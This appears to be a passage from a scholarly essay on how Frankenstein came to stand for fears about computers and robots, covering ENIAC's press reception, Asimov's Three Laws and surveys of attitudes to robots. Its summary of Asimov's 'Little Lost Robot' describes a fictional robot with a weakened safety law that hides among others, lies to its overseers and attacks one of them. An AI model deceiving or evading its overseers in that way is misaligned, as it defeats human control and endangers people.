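Two magazine articles for the novel's bicentenary gave incompatible accounts of its nineteenth-century readers. According to Prospect's *Frankenstein, a tale of scientific hubris* (2018), a message for the ethics of science was one that "no one apparently drew in the nineteenth century". In Reason's *Victor Frankenstein Is the Real Monster*, the American science journalist Ronald Bailey says people used the book as a warning against freewheeling experiment "almost from the moment of its publication". Both articles treat the warning as a misreading of Shelley and disagree only about when it began.

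Taken literally, the claim in Prospect is false. Two reviewers in 1818 had already suggested a moral about the limits of human power, and the playbills for Peake's play advertised one in 1823. It is fair to reply that these are religious warnings about offending God, and that none discusses how a man of science should behave towards his colleagues, the public or the thing he makes. But *The Examiner*'s reviewer answered the play by defending the pursuit of knowledge. Whether some knowledge is off limits is a question about the ethics of science, and Londoners were arguing about it because of Frankenstein five years after the novel appeared.

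Bailey is therefore right about the starting date. For the nineteenth century, though, Reason relies on Peake's play, then moves on to the 1931 film and the atomic bomb. The better-known uses in between do not show a steady tradition of warnings about science. Canning, the *Punch* artists and Gaskell all used the story to make political points, and Holmes was joking about arithmetic. New London stage versions in 1849 and 1887 were burlesques. By the 1890s novelists were writing about reckless experimenters, as H. G. Wells did in *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), whose title character carves animals into something like people and is killed by one of them. Baldick, writing a century later, connects such books with Shelley's, but that is not evidence that readers at the time took a lesson from *Frankenstein* itself.

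Scholars have picked out these famous examples, but nobody has checked how representative they are of all the period's sermons, lectures and newspaper columns, which may well contain more warnings about science. The available evidence suggests that the story was given a scientific moral from its first year, but that political uses were more prominent for most of the century. Butler and Bierce described a fear of machines without mentioning Frankenstein, and Holmes, who did use the name in writing about machines, expressed no such fear.

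## The press and the ENIAC computer, 1946

The US Army unveiled ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, in Philadelphia on 14 February 1946. On 26 February the *Los Alamos Times*, the newspaper of the New Mexico town where scientists had designed the atomic bomb, called it "a mathematical Frankenstein". Out of context, the phrase sounds like a warning about thinking machines.

In context, the comparison with Frankenstein is a compliment. The computer scientist Dianne Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, quotes the sentence it comes from. The writer says the machine covers "in one lightning-swift stride" calculations that would take a human brain countless "head-throbbing days", and makes none of the mistakes a person might make. Nothing in the sentence suggests that the machine might escape, disobey or hurt anyone. Martin quotes no more of the article, so the writer may have expressed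 doubts elsewhere, but this comparison is about size and speed.

The novel supports that comparison fairly well, since Shelley's creature is about eight feet tall and crosses the glacier faster than any human could. It offers less support for the idea that the creature is free from error, because he badly misjudges how the De Laceys will receive him. Holmes had already linked the monster with freedom from error, but he was joking about arithmetic, while the Los Alamos writer was impressed.

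Local pride probably helped. The article's headline was "Hill Men Helped Make ENIAC Atom-Conscious", and residents called Los Alamos "the Hill". Seidel explains in *From Mars to Minerva* that ENIAC's first job was the "Los Alamos problem", a calculation for Edward Teller's hydrogen bomb design. For a writer who wanted to warn about scientists and their creations, the bomb would have been a much better subject than the machine's speed.

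### Brains, robots and one Frankenstein

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC to calculate firing tables for the Army's guns, but finished it after the war ended. It weighed 30 tons and had more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. At a demonstration for the press, the mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers in a second. He then had it compute the path of a shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to land. A person with a desk calculator needed about three days for the same calculation. The organisers had reason to impress reporters, because several leading computer builders had dismissed ENIAC as a waste of public money and the university wanted support for its next machine.

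Martin dates the press conference to Saturday 14 February 1946 and says the stories appeared in the next day's Sunday papers. That day was a Thursday, and most of the headlines she prints come from Friday's papers, but the error does not affect her argument.

She studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, which she found in the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware. She worked mainly from the headlines, reasoning that many people read nothing else. She sorted the nouns by what they compared ENIAC to, the adjectives by the qualities they gave it, and the verbs by the actions they described. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

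Her lists contain 36 headlines about ENIAC. Ten include the word "brain", though one of those says only "Brain Child", and six include "robot". None includes "Frankenstein" or "monster". The Los Alamos phrase came from the body of an article, so a count of headlines would have missed it. Other papers used "Mechanical Einstein", and the *New York Post* reported that the machine "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet".

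The clippings came from the personal papers of two computer pioneers, John Mauchly and John Atanasoff, which had ended up among the court documents of a later dispute between Sperry Rand and Honeywell. Martin assumes that the clippings represent the coverage as a whole, although they aren't a random sample. That seems reasonable for the general tone, since they come from newspapers all over the United States, but it would be unwise to conclude that only one journalist in the country thought of Frankenstein.

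Martin finds the pictures at least as revealing as the words. Editors passed over a group photograph of the eight men responsible for ENIAC and printed pictures of a huge room of wires and switches, with small people who seemed to serve the machine. She compares these with the 1927 science-fiction film *Metropolis*. In June, *Mechanix Illustrated* laid a picture of ENIAC over a drawing of a human brain.

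Some coverage was much calmer. *Time* described ENIAC as the "latest and greatest mechanical brain", but said that it "does nothing mysterious", because even a complicated problem comes down to a great deal of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In New Zealand, the Christchurch *Press* headlined its report "Mathematical Marvel" and reported the experts' hope of rebuilding scientific affairs "on new foundations".

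### The engineers object

Several of the people who built computers disliked terms like "robot brain". The *New York Journal-American* used the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", but in the article the War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* much the same. That autumn he wrote to a high-school student that a calculating machine didn't know any algebra, only arithmetic, and that bigger machines would increase the country's need for people trained in mathematics. The other inventor, J. Presper Eckert, said he was puzzled that nobody had built such a machine ten or fifteen years earlier, since the parts had been available.

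The best-known protest came from Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician and physicist who had gone to Philadelphia to test ENIAC. In October 1946 he described it in *Nature* as "An Electronic Calculating Machine". On 1 November *The Times* of London published an article about it headed "An Electronic Brain", and Hartree wrote to complain. The paper printed his letter on 7 November under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes his main point, that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book, Hartree supported this with Ada Lovelace's remark from the 1840s that Babbage's engine had "no pretensions to originate anything".

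If Hartree was right, a computer could not turn on its makers as Shelley's creature does, because it would have no aims beyond the ones they gave it. His letter does not rule out operators giving an instruction without foreseeing the result, a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener soon stressed.

Martin also quotes a November 1946 newspaper in which the mathematician Alan Turing, who was designing a British computer called ACE, rejects the idea that it could completely replace the human brain. He adds that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". The reporter had probably confused Turing with Hartree, whom the remark about Nazism suits better. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves contrasts that remark with the proposal to give machines "fair play" in competing with people intellectually, which was much closer to Turing's own view.

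Some scientists, like journalists, compared computers to brains. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) examines early BBC radio talks about computers. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, told listeners that he hoped ACE would match "a rather higher level of the brain" than American machines did. Jones finds no suggestion of anxiety in the talk. Even Hartree, speaking on the BBC a month later, thought it fair to credit computers with "a limited amount of judgement". In 1951 Turing acknowledged on the air that most scientists probably considered the phrase "mechanical brain" a newspaper stunt, but he defended it, arguing that if real brains were a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer could be a brain.

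*Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s, criticises Martin's work on this point. In an earlier paper she had described journalists exaggerating the powers of computers while computer scientists tried to correct them. But researchers also wrote articles comparing computers to brains and promising that future machines would overcome present limits. *Slice of Life*, a South China Morning Post column looking back at the newspaper's reports from 1947, calls Cambridge University's computer a "memory-monster", though "monster" there seems to mean little more than large and capable. Some of the people who built computers were no more restrained than the journalists. In the same story the laboratory's director, M. V. Wilkes, says that the computer might even solve philosophical problems "too difficult for us".

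### Did the headlines make people afraid?

Martin argues that the headlines were a major factor in how the public saw computers for decades. She cites surveys by various researchers from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, all of which found that a significant number of people still thought of computers as "awesome thinking machines". These people agreed, for example, that computers could think like a human being, that there was no limit to what they could do, or that "electronic brain machines" were strange and frightening. Martin points out that newspapers had described computers in just this way.

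The attitudes in the surveys match the headlines, but this doesn't show that the headlines caused them. The first of these surveys came seventeen years after the unveiling, and Martin has no survey from before 1946 to compare it with. Nor does she compare people who had read the headlines with people who had not. By 1963 Americans had also met computers in films, advertisements, science fiction and their own offices. Journalists may have used the word "brain" because their readers already thought of calculating machines that way, in which case the attitude would have partly produced the headlines. The wording of one question may also have influenced the answers, because it used the metaphor itself, asking about "electronic brain machines".

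Early in the paper, Martin cites research on the mass media to say that the press is a contributing cause of public attitudes but "not a primary" one. That fits her evidence better than her stronger claim, near the end, that the press conference had an "enormous impact" on how people understood computing.

The survey questions also mix several attitudes. Agreeing that computers "stagger your imagination" suggests awe, while agreeing that they are frightening suggests fear. Someone could believe that machines can be smarter than people without feeling either, and that belief now seems more plausible than Martin expected. None of the statements she lists is about machines turning on their makers, which is the fear people usually have in mind when they mention Frankenstein. Even proof that headlines had shaped the answers would therefore tell us little about that fear.

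Office workers in the 1950s had a more immediate worry, that computers would take their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* presents the research of Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, who found boxes of cartoons and press cuttings about computers in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, an executive looks tearfully at a button that does the job he had when he joined the firm. Yood agrees with Martin that the brain metaphor made people anxious, but he thinks no single thing made computers seem threatening. Before buying a computer, companies sent in efficiency experts to ask employees exactly what they did all day, and the employees concluded that they might be replaced. Manufacturers responded to these fears with a publicity campaign and testimony before Congress.

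A 1961 government study of 2,800 employees affected by the arrival of a large computer found that only nine had lost their jobs. Yood considers the figure somewhat misleading, because some firms moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. In any case, a clerk who fears replacement fears a machine that does exactly what the employer bought it to do. That is Marx's complaint about the factory, and it has little to do with Victor losing control of his creature.

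### Brains and robots before 1946

Aristotle Tympas, a historian of technology, has argued on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group for historians of computing, that the public had been used to mechanical brains for decades before ENIAC. He says people had described every kind of earlier calculating device he studied as intelligent, and had even called the slide rule "brainy". He thinks this is why so few people objected after 1945 when journalists described the electronic computer as a thinking machine.

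On the list, Tympas quotes a 1948 article from Atlanta about an "electromechanical brain" at Georgia Tech that had "thought out" how to reroute electricity in India. That article by itself cannot support a claim about the years before 1946, but older newspapers do. In 1927 the Poverty Bay Herald used the headline *Thinking Machine* for a report on a device that could do calculations that would take an engineer between a month and a year. In 1929 another New Zealand newspaper promised readers a manufactured "Brain" able to solve problems that baffled mathematicians, in an article about robots called *Mechanical Men*. Martin is probably right that ENIAC introduced many people to electronic computers, but the language she finds in the headlines was already about twenty years old.

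Journalists had also been using Frankenstein's name for robots. The Waipawa Mail's *Modern Frankenstein* (1928) reports that a mechanical man would soon open a model engineering exhibition in London by standing up, bowing and delivering a speech, with a person supplying the voice by wireless. Nothing in the article is frightening, and the only problem it mentions is that the inventors were unhappy with how the lips moved. As at Los Alamos, the name seems to mean only an impressive artificial man.

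By contrast, *Monster That Man Has Made*, which the *Rotorua Morning Post* printed in September 1932, is a real warning. It describes Televox, a robot that could switch on a light when spoken to, and a newer one that could walk, sit down and smoke cigarettes. The writer thinks that if engineers combined all the existing robots in one body, the result would live and think but have no love or pity. The article compares these "mechanical slaves", which would also put people out of work, with a creature that Frankenstein "could not control". It connects both with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers rise up and kill nearly everyone.

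This is close to the modern use of the metaphor, fourteen years before ENIAC, but it owes more to the cinema than to Shelley. The article credits her with the story, but in its summary the monster is imprisoned, escapes, murders several people and is killed by its hunters, which is roughly the plot of the Hollywood film released the year before. In the novel nobody locks the creature up, and it is still alive at the end. The article also describes the monster as moved only by "hate and destruction". It omits the firewood the creature gathers for a poor family, the girl it saves from drowning and everything else that might make a reader ask how people had treated it.

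These newspapers are in New Zealand's digital archive, and much of their technology coverage came from Britain and America. They show that people used the metaphor for robots well before 1946, but not how often or who used it first.

### Dread, and a friendlier UNIVAC

The excitement over ENIAC may have concealed some dread. According to the philosopher Noël Carroll, monsters in fiction arouse fear because they are dangerous, and disgust because they fall between categories such as living and dead. A machine described as a brain falls between person and thing, so readers may have found computers monstrous without quite realising it. The phrase "mathematical Frankenstein" would then be an early sign of that dread.

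If the fear was unconscious, it is hard to verify, because a delighted headline counts as evidence for it just as much as an alarmed one. The Los Alamos sentence contains neither a threat nor any disgust. The evidence for fear is stronger in the following decade, when the unease was sometimes explicit. In December 1951 the broadcaster Edward Murrow told CBS viewers that he felt "considerable trepidation" about interviewing Whirlwind, a Navy computer. Even so, he soon had it calculate what the $24 paid for Manhattan in 1626 would have earned at six per cent, and he laughed when the answer came to about four billion dollars.

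People could also describe a computer as human to make it less alarming, as CBS did in 1952. The network arranged to forecast that year's presidential election with UNIVAC, a Remington Rand computer. Sig Mickelson, its director of news and public affairs, knew that the novelty would attract viewers, but suspected they weren't ready for too much high technology. He later recalled that "we decided to humanise it, to treat it gently and semihumorously". On election night, the presenter Charles Collingwood asked UNIVAC for its prediction and, when nothing came back, called it "very impolite". The equipment beside him was a stand-in for the real machine, which was in Philadelphia. The rival network NBC called its own computer Mike and joked that he needed a cooling system to keep him from sweating.

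By half past eight, with about five per cent of the vote counted, UNIVAC had predicted an Eisenhower landslide. The experts had expected a close race, so the engineers assumed that the computer was wrong and kept the forecast off the air for about two hours while they recalculated. The original forecast was accurate to within four electoral votes. One engineer later admitted that some of them had trusted the Gallup poll more than their own machine. The computer seemed slow and confused to viewers at home, and a *New York Times* critic called it "more of a nuisance than a help".

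The joke in a 1950s Warner Brothers cartoon depends on a similar lack of awe. Wile E. Coyote keeps asking a do-it-yourself UNIVAC how to catch Bugs Bunny, and he gets hurt every time he follows its suggestions. At the end Bugs climbs out of the machine, where he has been writing the answers, much as a hidden player once operated Maelzel's chess automaton.

### Frankenstein in the computer age

Writers continued to apply the name Frankenstein to computers in the 1950s without settling on a meaning. Early in 1954 the *Daily Mail* sent a reporter to New York to see an IBM 701 translate a Russian sentence. Barber (1954), in *Noel Barber Meets the Brain*, placed it in a world of "Frankenstein monsters, or think-machines" that obey man's every whim. In the novel, however, the creature demands obedience from Victor: "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" Barber reported a scientist's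 remark that the machine would do nothing without instructions, but he still called it "almost diabolical" and finished by worrying about the "terrifying powers" that people were unleashing. The machine's speed and power alarmed him, but he gave no hint that it might have intentions of its own.

Others used the word "monster" more casually, or rejected such talk. In Radio & Television News' *Behind Giant Brains* (1957), a long-serving employee of a computer manufacturer calls the machine at work "the monster on the second floor". The Spectator (1949) wrote that Cambridge's new computer was "not a mechanical brain" and could not think. In the Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computing laboratory, said that computers "can't think any more than a stone".

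Berkeley (1949), a former colleague of Aiken's, disagreed with him about whether machines could think. He devoted the last chapter of his popular book on computers, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, to how society should control them. Like Isaac Asimov, who was by then writing stories about robots with built-in safeguards, he wanted something more useful than a warning. He began the chapter with a section on *Frankenstein*, which he called perhaps the first study of the possible consequences of a thinking machine. The creature isn't a machine, and Berkeley is wrong to say that it causes the death of Victor's whole family, since one brother survives. But he had read the novel with some care, and he mentions that Victor runs away at once and that the creature spends a year or two looking for fair treatment before it becomes bitter.

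He quoted Victor's warning about the danger of acquiring knowledge but rejected it, because he thought nobody could stop the flow of new technology or go back to the world before the war. He also doubted that robots would become dangerous of their own "free will". He worried instead about "antisocial human beings" getting hold of the controls, and about machines making people's skills worthless. He proposed public regulation, international inspection of automatic weapons, and a rule for dividing the profits of automation between its inventors and everyone else, including the people it put out of work. He conceded that all this would be easy only if people were reasonable.

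Berkeley agrees with the creature when it tells Victor, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". In the novel Victor owes that duty to the creature, but Berkeley didn't think anyone owed a computer happiness or company. He used the line to introduce the benefits robots could bring and the problem of sharing them fairly, so in his version the duty is to other people. But he kept the idea that a maker's responsibility continues after the work is finished, and wrote that it was "not right nor proper" for scientists to ignore what their discoveries might lead to. Lord Mountbatten had said much the same in a speech in November 1946, which The Press in Christchurch reported in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). He complained that scientists had been too ready to sit in ivory towers and wash their hands of the results of their inventions, an attitude he called "anti-social".

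## Asimov's "Frankenstein complex" and attempts to measure it

The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the terror that many people in his stories feel towards harmless robots. He was using the Frankenstein story to comment on the public, whereas until the 1940s people had mostly used it to comment on a machine, a crowd or a policy.

In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) explained that he had been responding to a recurring plot he grew tired of as a young reader of science fiction magazines in the 1930s: "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He thought the First World War, with its bombers and poison gas, had made the evil scientist a stock character, and that Čapek's *R.U.R.* had then shown writers how to use the character. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* also treats the play as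 the prototype for many later robot stories and films, in most of which the inventors lose control.

Asimov traced the plot back to Shelley, whose novel he read as another version of Faust. On this account, Victor seeks forbidden knowledge, can at best produce an intelligence without a soul, and deserves his punishment. Asimov adopted this hubris reading in order to reject its moral. His summary of the novel is fairer to the book. In it, the monster finds no place in human society and turns on its maker "in his misery", but Asimov leaves out the misery when he explains what the story means. Like Gaskell, he also added the idea that the monster has no soul.

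### Two sympathetic robots

Asimov presented himself as the writer who broke the pattern. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Frankenstein Monster* calls this "a trifle disingenuous", because others had already written about likeable robots. The brothers Earl and Otto Binder, writing together as Eando Binder, published "I, Robot" in January 1939. In their story, a scientist called Charles Link builds a robot in his basement and patiently teaches it to walk, talk and behave. Then a heavy object falls on Link and kills him. His housekeeper assumes that the robot, Adam Link, murdered him, and armed men come to destroy it. Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* that Link had hidden from it, and begins to understand why people are so sure of its guilt. It decides that a hearing is not worth several deaths, writes its confession and prepares to switch itself off.

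Binder stayed closer to Shelley than most people who borrowed from her. Adam tells its own story, as the creature does, and people attack it on sight. The main change is that its maker does not run away. Shelley never shows what would have happened if Victor had stayed. In Binder's version, the creature turns out well and the neighbours hunt it anyway. A fictional robot can't show what a real one would do, but the story does separate two faults that occur together in the novel, the maker's desertion and other people's cruelty.

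Asimov acknowledged that he began his first robot story, "Robbie", two months after reading Binder's "I, Robot". Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) recounts that Asimov's publisher gave his 1950 collection Binder's title against Asimov's wishes.

"Robbie" first appeared in September 1940. Robbie is a robot nursemaid that cannot speak, and eight-year-old Gloria Weston adores it. Her mother has it sent back to the manufacturer. Gloria pines for it, and her father arranges for her to find it working in a factory. Robbie saves her life when she runs into the path of a vehicle.

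Mrs Weston is the first of Asimov's frightened people. In the version Asimov revised for the collection, she says that the robot has no soul and that "some little jigger" might come loose and send it berserk. She also complains, correctly, that Gloria will not play with other children, an objection that has little to do with Frankenstein. Her husband replies that plenty of children would rather have their dog than their father. The rescue shows that Robbie is safe but does not answer the complaint about Gloria's friends.

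### A robot as a tool

In a later introduction, Asimov recalled being tired of robots that were "unrealistically noble" as well as of the wicked ones. He wanted to treat them as machines with safeguards. The original "Robbie" does not state any rules, and Gloria's father simply says that a robot built to look after a child cannot help being kind. Asimov worked out the rules over the next two years, partly in conversation with his editor, John W. Campbell, and set out all three in "Runaround" (1942). These Three Laws of Robotics, which even reached a European Parliament resolution in 2017, amount to the following:

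1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov reasoned that a robot is a manufactured object, and manufacturers already try to make their products safe. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. Engineers will design a robot's thinking, so they can build safeguards into it. He promised safety only "as complete as men can make it", not perfection. He thought giving up the knowledge altogether would be a return to the ape.

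This is a good answer to the hubris reading. If a robot is an artifact like a staircase, making one is no more impious than making the other. The argument also identifies something Victor did wrong, since he took no precautions before waking an eight-foot being. But a hilt protects the hand whatever anyone means by "harm", while the First Law works only if the robot can recognise harm, predict it and weigh it against its orders. Asimov's engineers have a fictional technology, the positronic brain, that lets them build such a rule in. The argument depends on real engineers being able to do the same.

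### "Little Lost Robot"

The phrase "Frankenstein complex" first appears in Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, March 1947). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and Wiktionary both give this date. Asimov had written about this fear of robots earlier, and gave as an example "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942), in which people run from a lost robot or shoot at it when it only wants to get back to work. But the manufacturer's own mathematician also panics, with reason, because the company designed the robot's brain for the moon and nobody can tell how it will react to Earth.

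In "Little Lost Robot", physicists on a secret asteroid base sometimes work in gamma radiation that is harmless to them in short doses but destroys robots' brains. The First Law makes the robots rush in to rescue the physicists, which either stops the work or ruins an expensive robot. The government therefore gets the manufacturer to make a few robots with a modified First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Officials keep this secret because their main defence against the opponents of robots has been that the First Law is unbreakable.

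A physicist swears at a modified robot, Nestor 10, and tells it to lose itself. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical robots on a visiting ship, and all sixty-three deny being Nestor 10. The manufacturer sends its robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, and its mathematical director, Peter Bogert. Calvin says they should destroy all sixty-three. Bogert, with "sympathetic amusement", tells her that "this Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting has a certain justification", but that the company has only modified the law.

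Asimov introduced the phrase as a put-down of Calvin, the character who knows most about robots. She admires robots in general, and elsewhere in the collection calls them "a cleaner better breed than we are". She is worried about one alteration, and can explain how it might kill someone. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight over a man without breaking any law, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch it. It could then change its mind and let the weight fall, because its version of the First Law forbids harming people but not failing to save them.

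Finding Nestor 10 takes three experiments. In the first, a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. All the robots leap forward to save him, including Nestor 10, which is faking. For the second, Calvin tells them that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man. She expects the sixty-two normal robots to go anyway and Nestor 10 to stay put, but none of them moves. One robot had argued the night before that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody, and the others found this reasonable. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10 is talking the others out of what it cannot do itself, so a fault in one robot has changed the behaviour of sixty-two sound ones.

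For the last experiment, Calvin sits under the weight herself. She warns the robots of gamma rays but uses harmless infrared, and only a robot trained at the base can tell the difference. Nestor 10 starts forward, which identifies it. It then comes at her and forces her to the ground, saying that no one must find it. The physicist destroys it with a burst of radiation. Calvin thinks that what remained of the First Law was still holding it back.

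Asimov could fairly claim that the story supports him, since the normal robots hurt nobody and the trouble starts only when people tamper with a safeguard. But his case for trusting robots depends on trusting the people who build them, and in this story they weaken the law for the sake of a space drive. Unlike Victor, the company has a customer, the government, which has offered it a fortune and threatened it with anti-robot legislation if it refuses.

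Calvin's theory is harder to reconcile with Asimov's comparison of robots to pressure cookers and staircases, which cannot resent people. She says that all normal life resents domination, and that robots are stronger than their owners and in some ways cleverer, so only the First Law keeps them "slavish". The robots in the story call humans "master", and Calvin and Bogert call the robots "boy". Canning, too, had described a powerful being that its owners could not safely release, although he at least said that he meant to release it eventually.

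### Does anyone have it?

Asimov invented the public in his stories, so the stories are not evidence of how real people feel about robots. Researchers have tested a related idea, which Frédéric Kaplan put forward in 2004. According to *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (2011), by Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, Kaplan thought that Western cultures treat making a humanlike machine as a transgression in itself, while Japanese culture has no such taboo. His "Frankenstein Syndrome" differs from Asimov's complex, because someone could think it wrong to build a humanoid robot without expecting it to attack anyone, or expect an attack without thinking it wrong to build one.

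The 2011 survey put open questions to 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan, and the results went against Kaplan. About half of the British answers contained nothing negative about humanoid robots becoming common, compared with 29 per cent of the Japanese ones, and the Japanese were nearly three times as likely to mention harm to people's minds or social lives. However, British respondents objected more to giving robots work that seemed to need human qualities, such as caring for people or making decisions. In both countries, roughly four in five or more said that their impressions of robots came at least partly from fiction. Asimov was probably right that stories shape people's expectations, although these stories had not made the British especially fearful.

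The researchers used the answers to build the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, thirty statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire* (2013), Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn compared 146 Westerners with a Japanese group drawn from a sample of 1,000 and matched by age and sex. The Westerners were again more positive. They also had weaker objections of principle, averaging 2.55 against 3.06. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so both groups tended to reject statements such as the one calling humanoid robots blasphemous.

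The researchers still found some support for Kaplan, because the Westerners' answers were more consistent. Those who disliked robots in one respect tended to dislike them in others. A single underlying attitude may well explain this, but it need not involve a taboo, since a group of people who varied in how much they liked robots would produce the same pattern.

Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (2015), tried again with more careful sampling. A survey company recruited 100 people in each country, half of them in their twenties and half in their fifties. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements that people tend to answer alike, and kept three groups of them:

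| Scale | Statements | Examples | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 9 | Humanoid robots would take jobs, make us lazier or be a bad influence on children | British respondents clearly more negative |
| Expectation | 8 | They can make life easier and help to care for elderly people | No overall difference |
| Root anxiety | 3 | Developing them is blasphemous, or belongs to a science humans should not study | No difference |

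This time the British respondents were more negative, the reverse of both earlier surveys. The change in recruitment may explain much of this, since the Western respondents in 2013 had answered advertisements on social media and a university intranet. A national difference that changes direction between surveys is weak evidence for a deep cultural taboo.

The root anxiety scale is more interesting because it comes close to measuring whether people accept the hubris reading. On average, people leaned slightly against it, scoring 9.9 on a scale from 3 to 21, where 12 is neutral. Religious commitment did not predict the answers, even to the statements about blasphemy, but the researchers measured commitment with a single question and caution that it may have missed something.

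The questionnaire is a poor test of Asimov's complex. Its negative scale includes the statement that robot makers should compensate accident victims, so a person who believes in ordinary legal liability scores higher for "negative feelings". Mrs Weston's worry about Gloria's friends would also raise her score. The statement closest to a robot takeover, that humanoid robots will dominate society, did not fit neatly into any one group, and the researchers dropped it. Like the American computer surveys of 1963 to 1991, the questionnaire has no statement about machines turning on their makers.

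It is also weak evidence about attitudes to artificial intelligence in general. The researchers told people that a humanoid robot has arms, legs and a head, and only one of the thirty statements mentions artificial intelligence. Some unease depends on a humanlike body. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until a robot that is almost but not quite human repels them. Victor's flight from the creature's face looks like this kind of reaction, and a program with no face cannot provoke it. The British objection to robots making decisions, however, applies equally well to software. A person can dislike humanoid robots and happily take advice from a chatbot, or enjoy humanoid robots and worry about who controls the chatbot.

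### Treating a worry as a symptom

Asimov defined the complex as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", a definition Aberystwyth University quotes on a page about technophobia. The university also quotes a 1981 passage in which he gave a reason for the fear, writing that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as human control over it decreases. That reason makes the fear sound like common sense.

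People still use the diagnosis to answer worries about robots. A reviewer in *The Times* summed up a book by Kate Darling as arguing that we should "ditch our 'Frankenstein complex' about a robot takeover" and think of robots as we do of domestic animals. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, trace Western fear of robots to the Bible, the legend of the Golem (a clay man who runs out of control) and the miseries of the industrial revolution. They conclude that there is "no real menace by robots" because the fear comes from culture and religion.

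That does not follow, because people can pick up a fear from a legend and still be right about the danger. Barthelmess and Furbach have a better argument, which is that engineers already design cars and aircraft for safety without any special laws of robotics. But they then say that military drones, which people build to do harm, urgently need legal rules. Here they are judging machines one at a time, as Calvin wanted to do.

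Calling the fear of robots a complex may help explain why people still worry about a robot that has already been shown to be safe, but it cannot replace showing that the robot is safe. Bogert tells the general in charge of the base that Calvin is "an extreme neurotic" with paranoid tendencies. He later finishes the calculation she asked for, which confirms that the modified robots are less stable than normal ones, but refuses to show it to her because he does not want to give her "ammunition".

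## Anne Mellor's reading: the novel as a critique of science

Anne Mellor, the literary scholar who compared the novel's two editions, argues in *Frankenstein: A Feminist Critique of Science* (1987) that the novel is an informed objection to one ideal of science, that of controlling nature. On her reading, Shelley had reasons for her objection, whereas Asimov thought people got their fear of robots from stories such as *Frankenstein* rather than by reasoning. Mellor's is probably the strongest scholarly case for reading the book as an indictment of science, because she relies on what Shelley knew of the science of her day as well as on what Victor says.

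### Describing nature and mastering it

Mellor contrasts "good" science, which describes nature carefully and reverently, with "bad" science, which manipulates nature for private ends. These are her terms, not Shelley's, and she associates each with real people whose work Shelley's circle discussed.

Mellor's good scientist is Erasmus Darwin, a physician and poet, and the grandfather of Charles. He proposed that living things had developed over perhaps millions of years from simple beginnings in the sea. He also ranked them by how they reproduce, from the simplest, which produce offspring alone, to "the most perfect orders of animals", which reproduce only sexually. Mellor sees Victor as reversing this, since he tries to start a new species quickly, by chemistry and without a mate. She also finds smaller parallels. For instance, she says Darwin came to blame most monstrous births on the father's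 imagination at conception, and Victor works in a nightly fever.

Mellor's chief example of bad science is Humphry Davy, the most celebrated chemist in Britain. Shelley probably read his 1802 introductory lecture on chemistry in October 1816, while she was working on the novel. Davy said chemistry had given people powers "which may be almost called creative". He said the chemist could question nature as "a master, active with his own instruments", rather than as a scholar who only tried to understand it.

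Mellor puts Luigi Galvani, a physiologist in Bologna who believed that animal tissue contained its own kind of electricity, on the same side. In January 1803 his nephew Giovanni Aldini ran a current through the corpse of a hanged murderer, George Forster, in London. The jaw quivered and one eye opened, and Aldini wrote that in better circumstances he might have restored the man to life. Aldini's experiment came before the novel, unlike Ure's similar one, and Mellor calls it the scientific prototype of Victor's.

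Mellor's evidence about Davy is good, but her evidence about Darwin is much weaker. The 1818 preface cites him as someone who thought an event like Victor's experiment "not of impossible occurrence". In the 1831 introduction, Byron and Percy Shelley discuss a rumour that he had made a piece of vermicelli move by itself. Both passages link him with Victor's project, whereas Mellor needs him to be its opposite. Darwin also did more than describe nature. He wanted farmers to spread the earth from burial grounds on their fields, once decaying bodies had enriched it. Mellor sees this as respect for the natural cycle and contrasts it with Victor's theft of bones from graveyards, but Darwin was also proposing to use the dead for human purposes.

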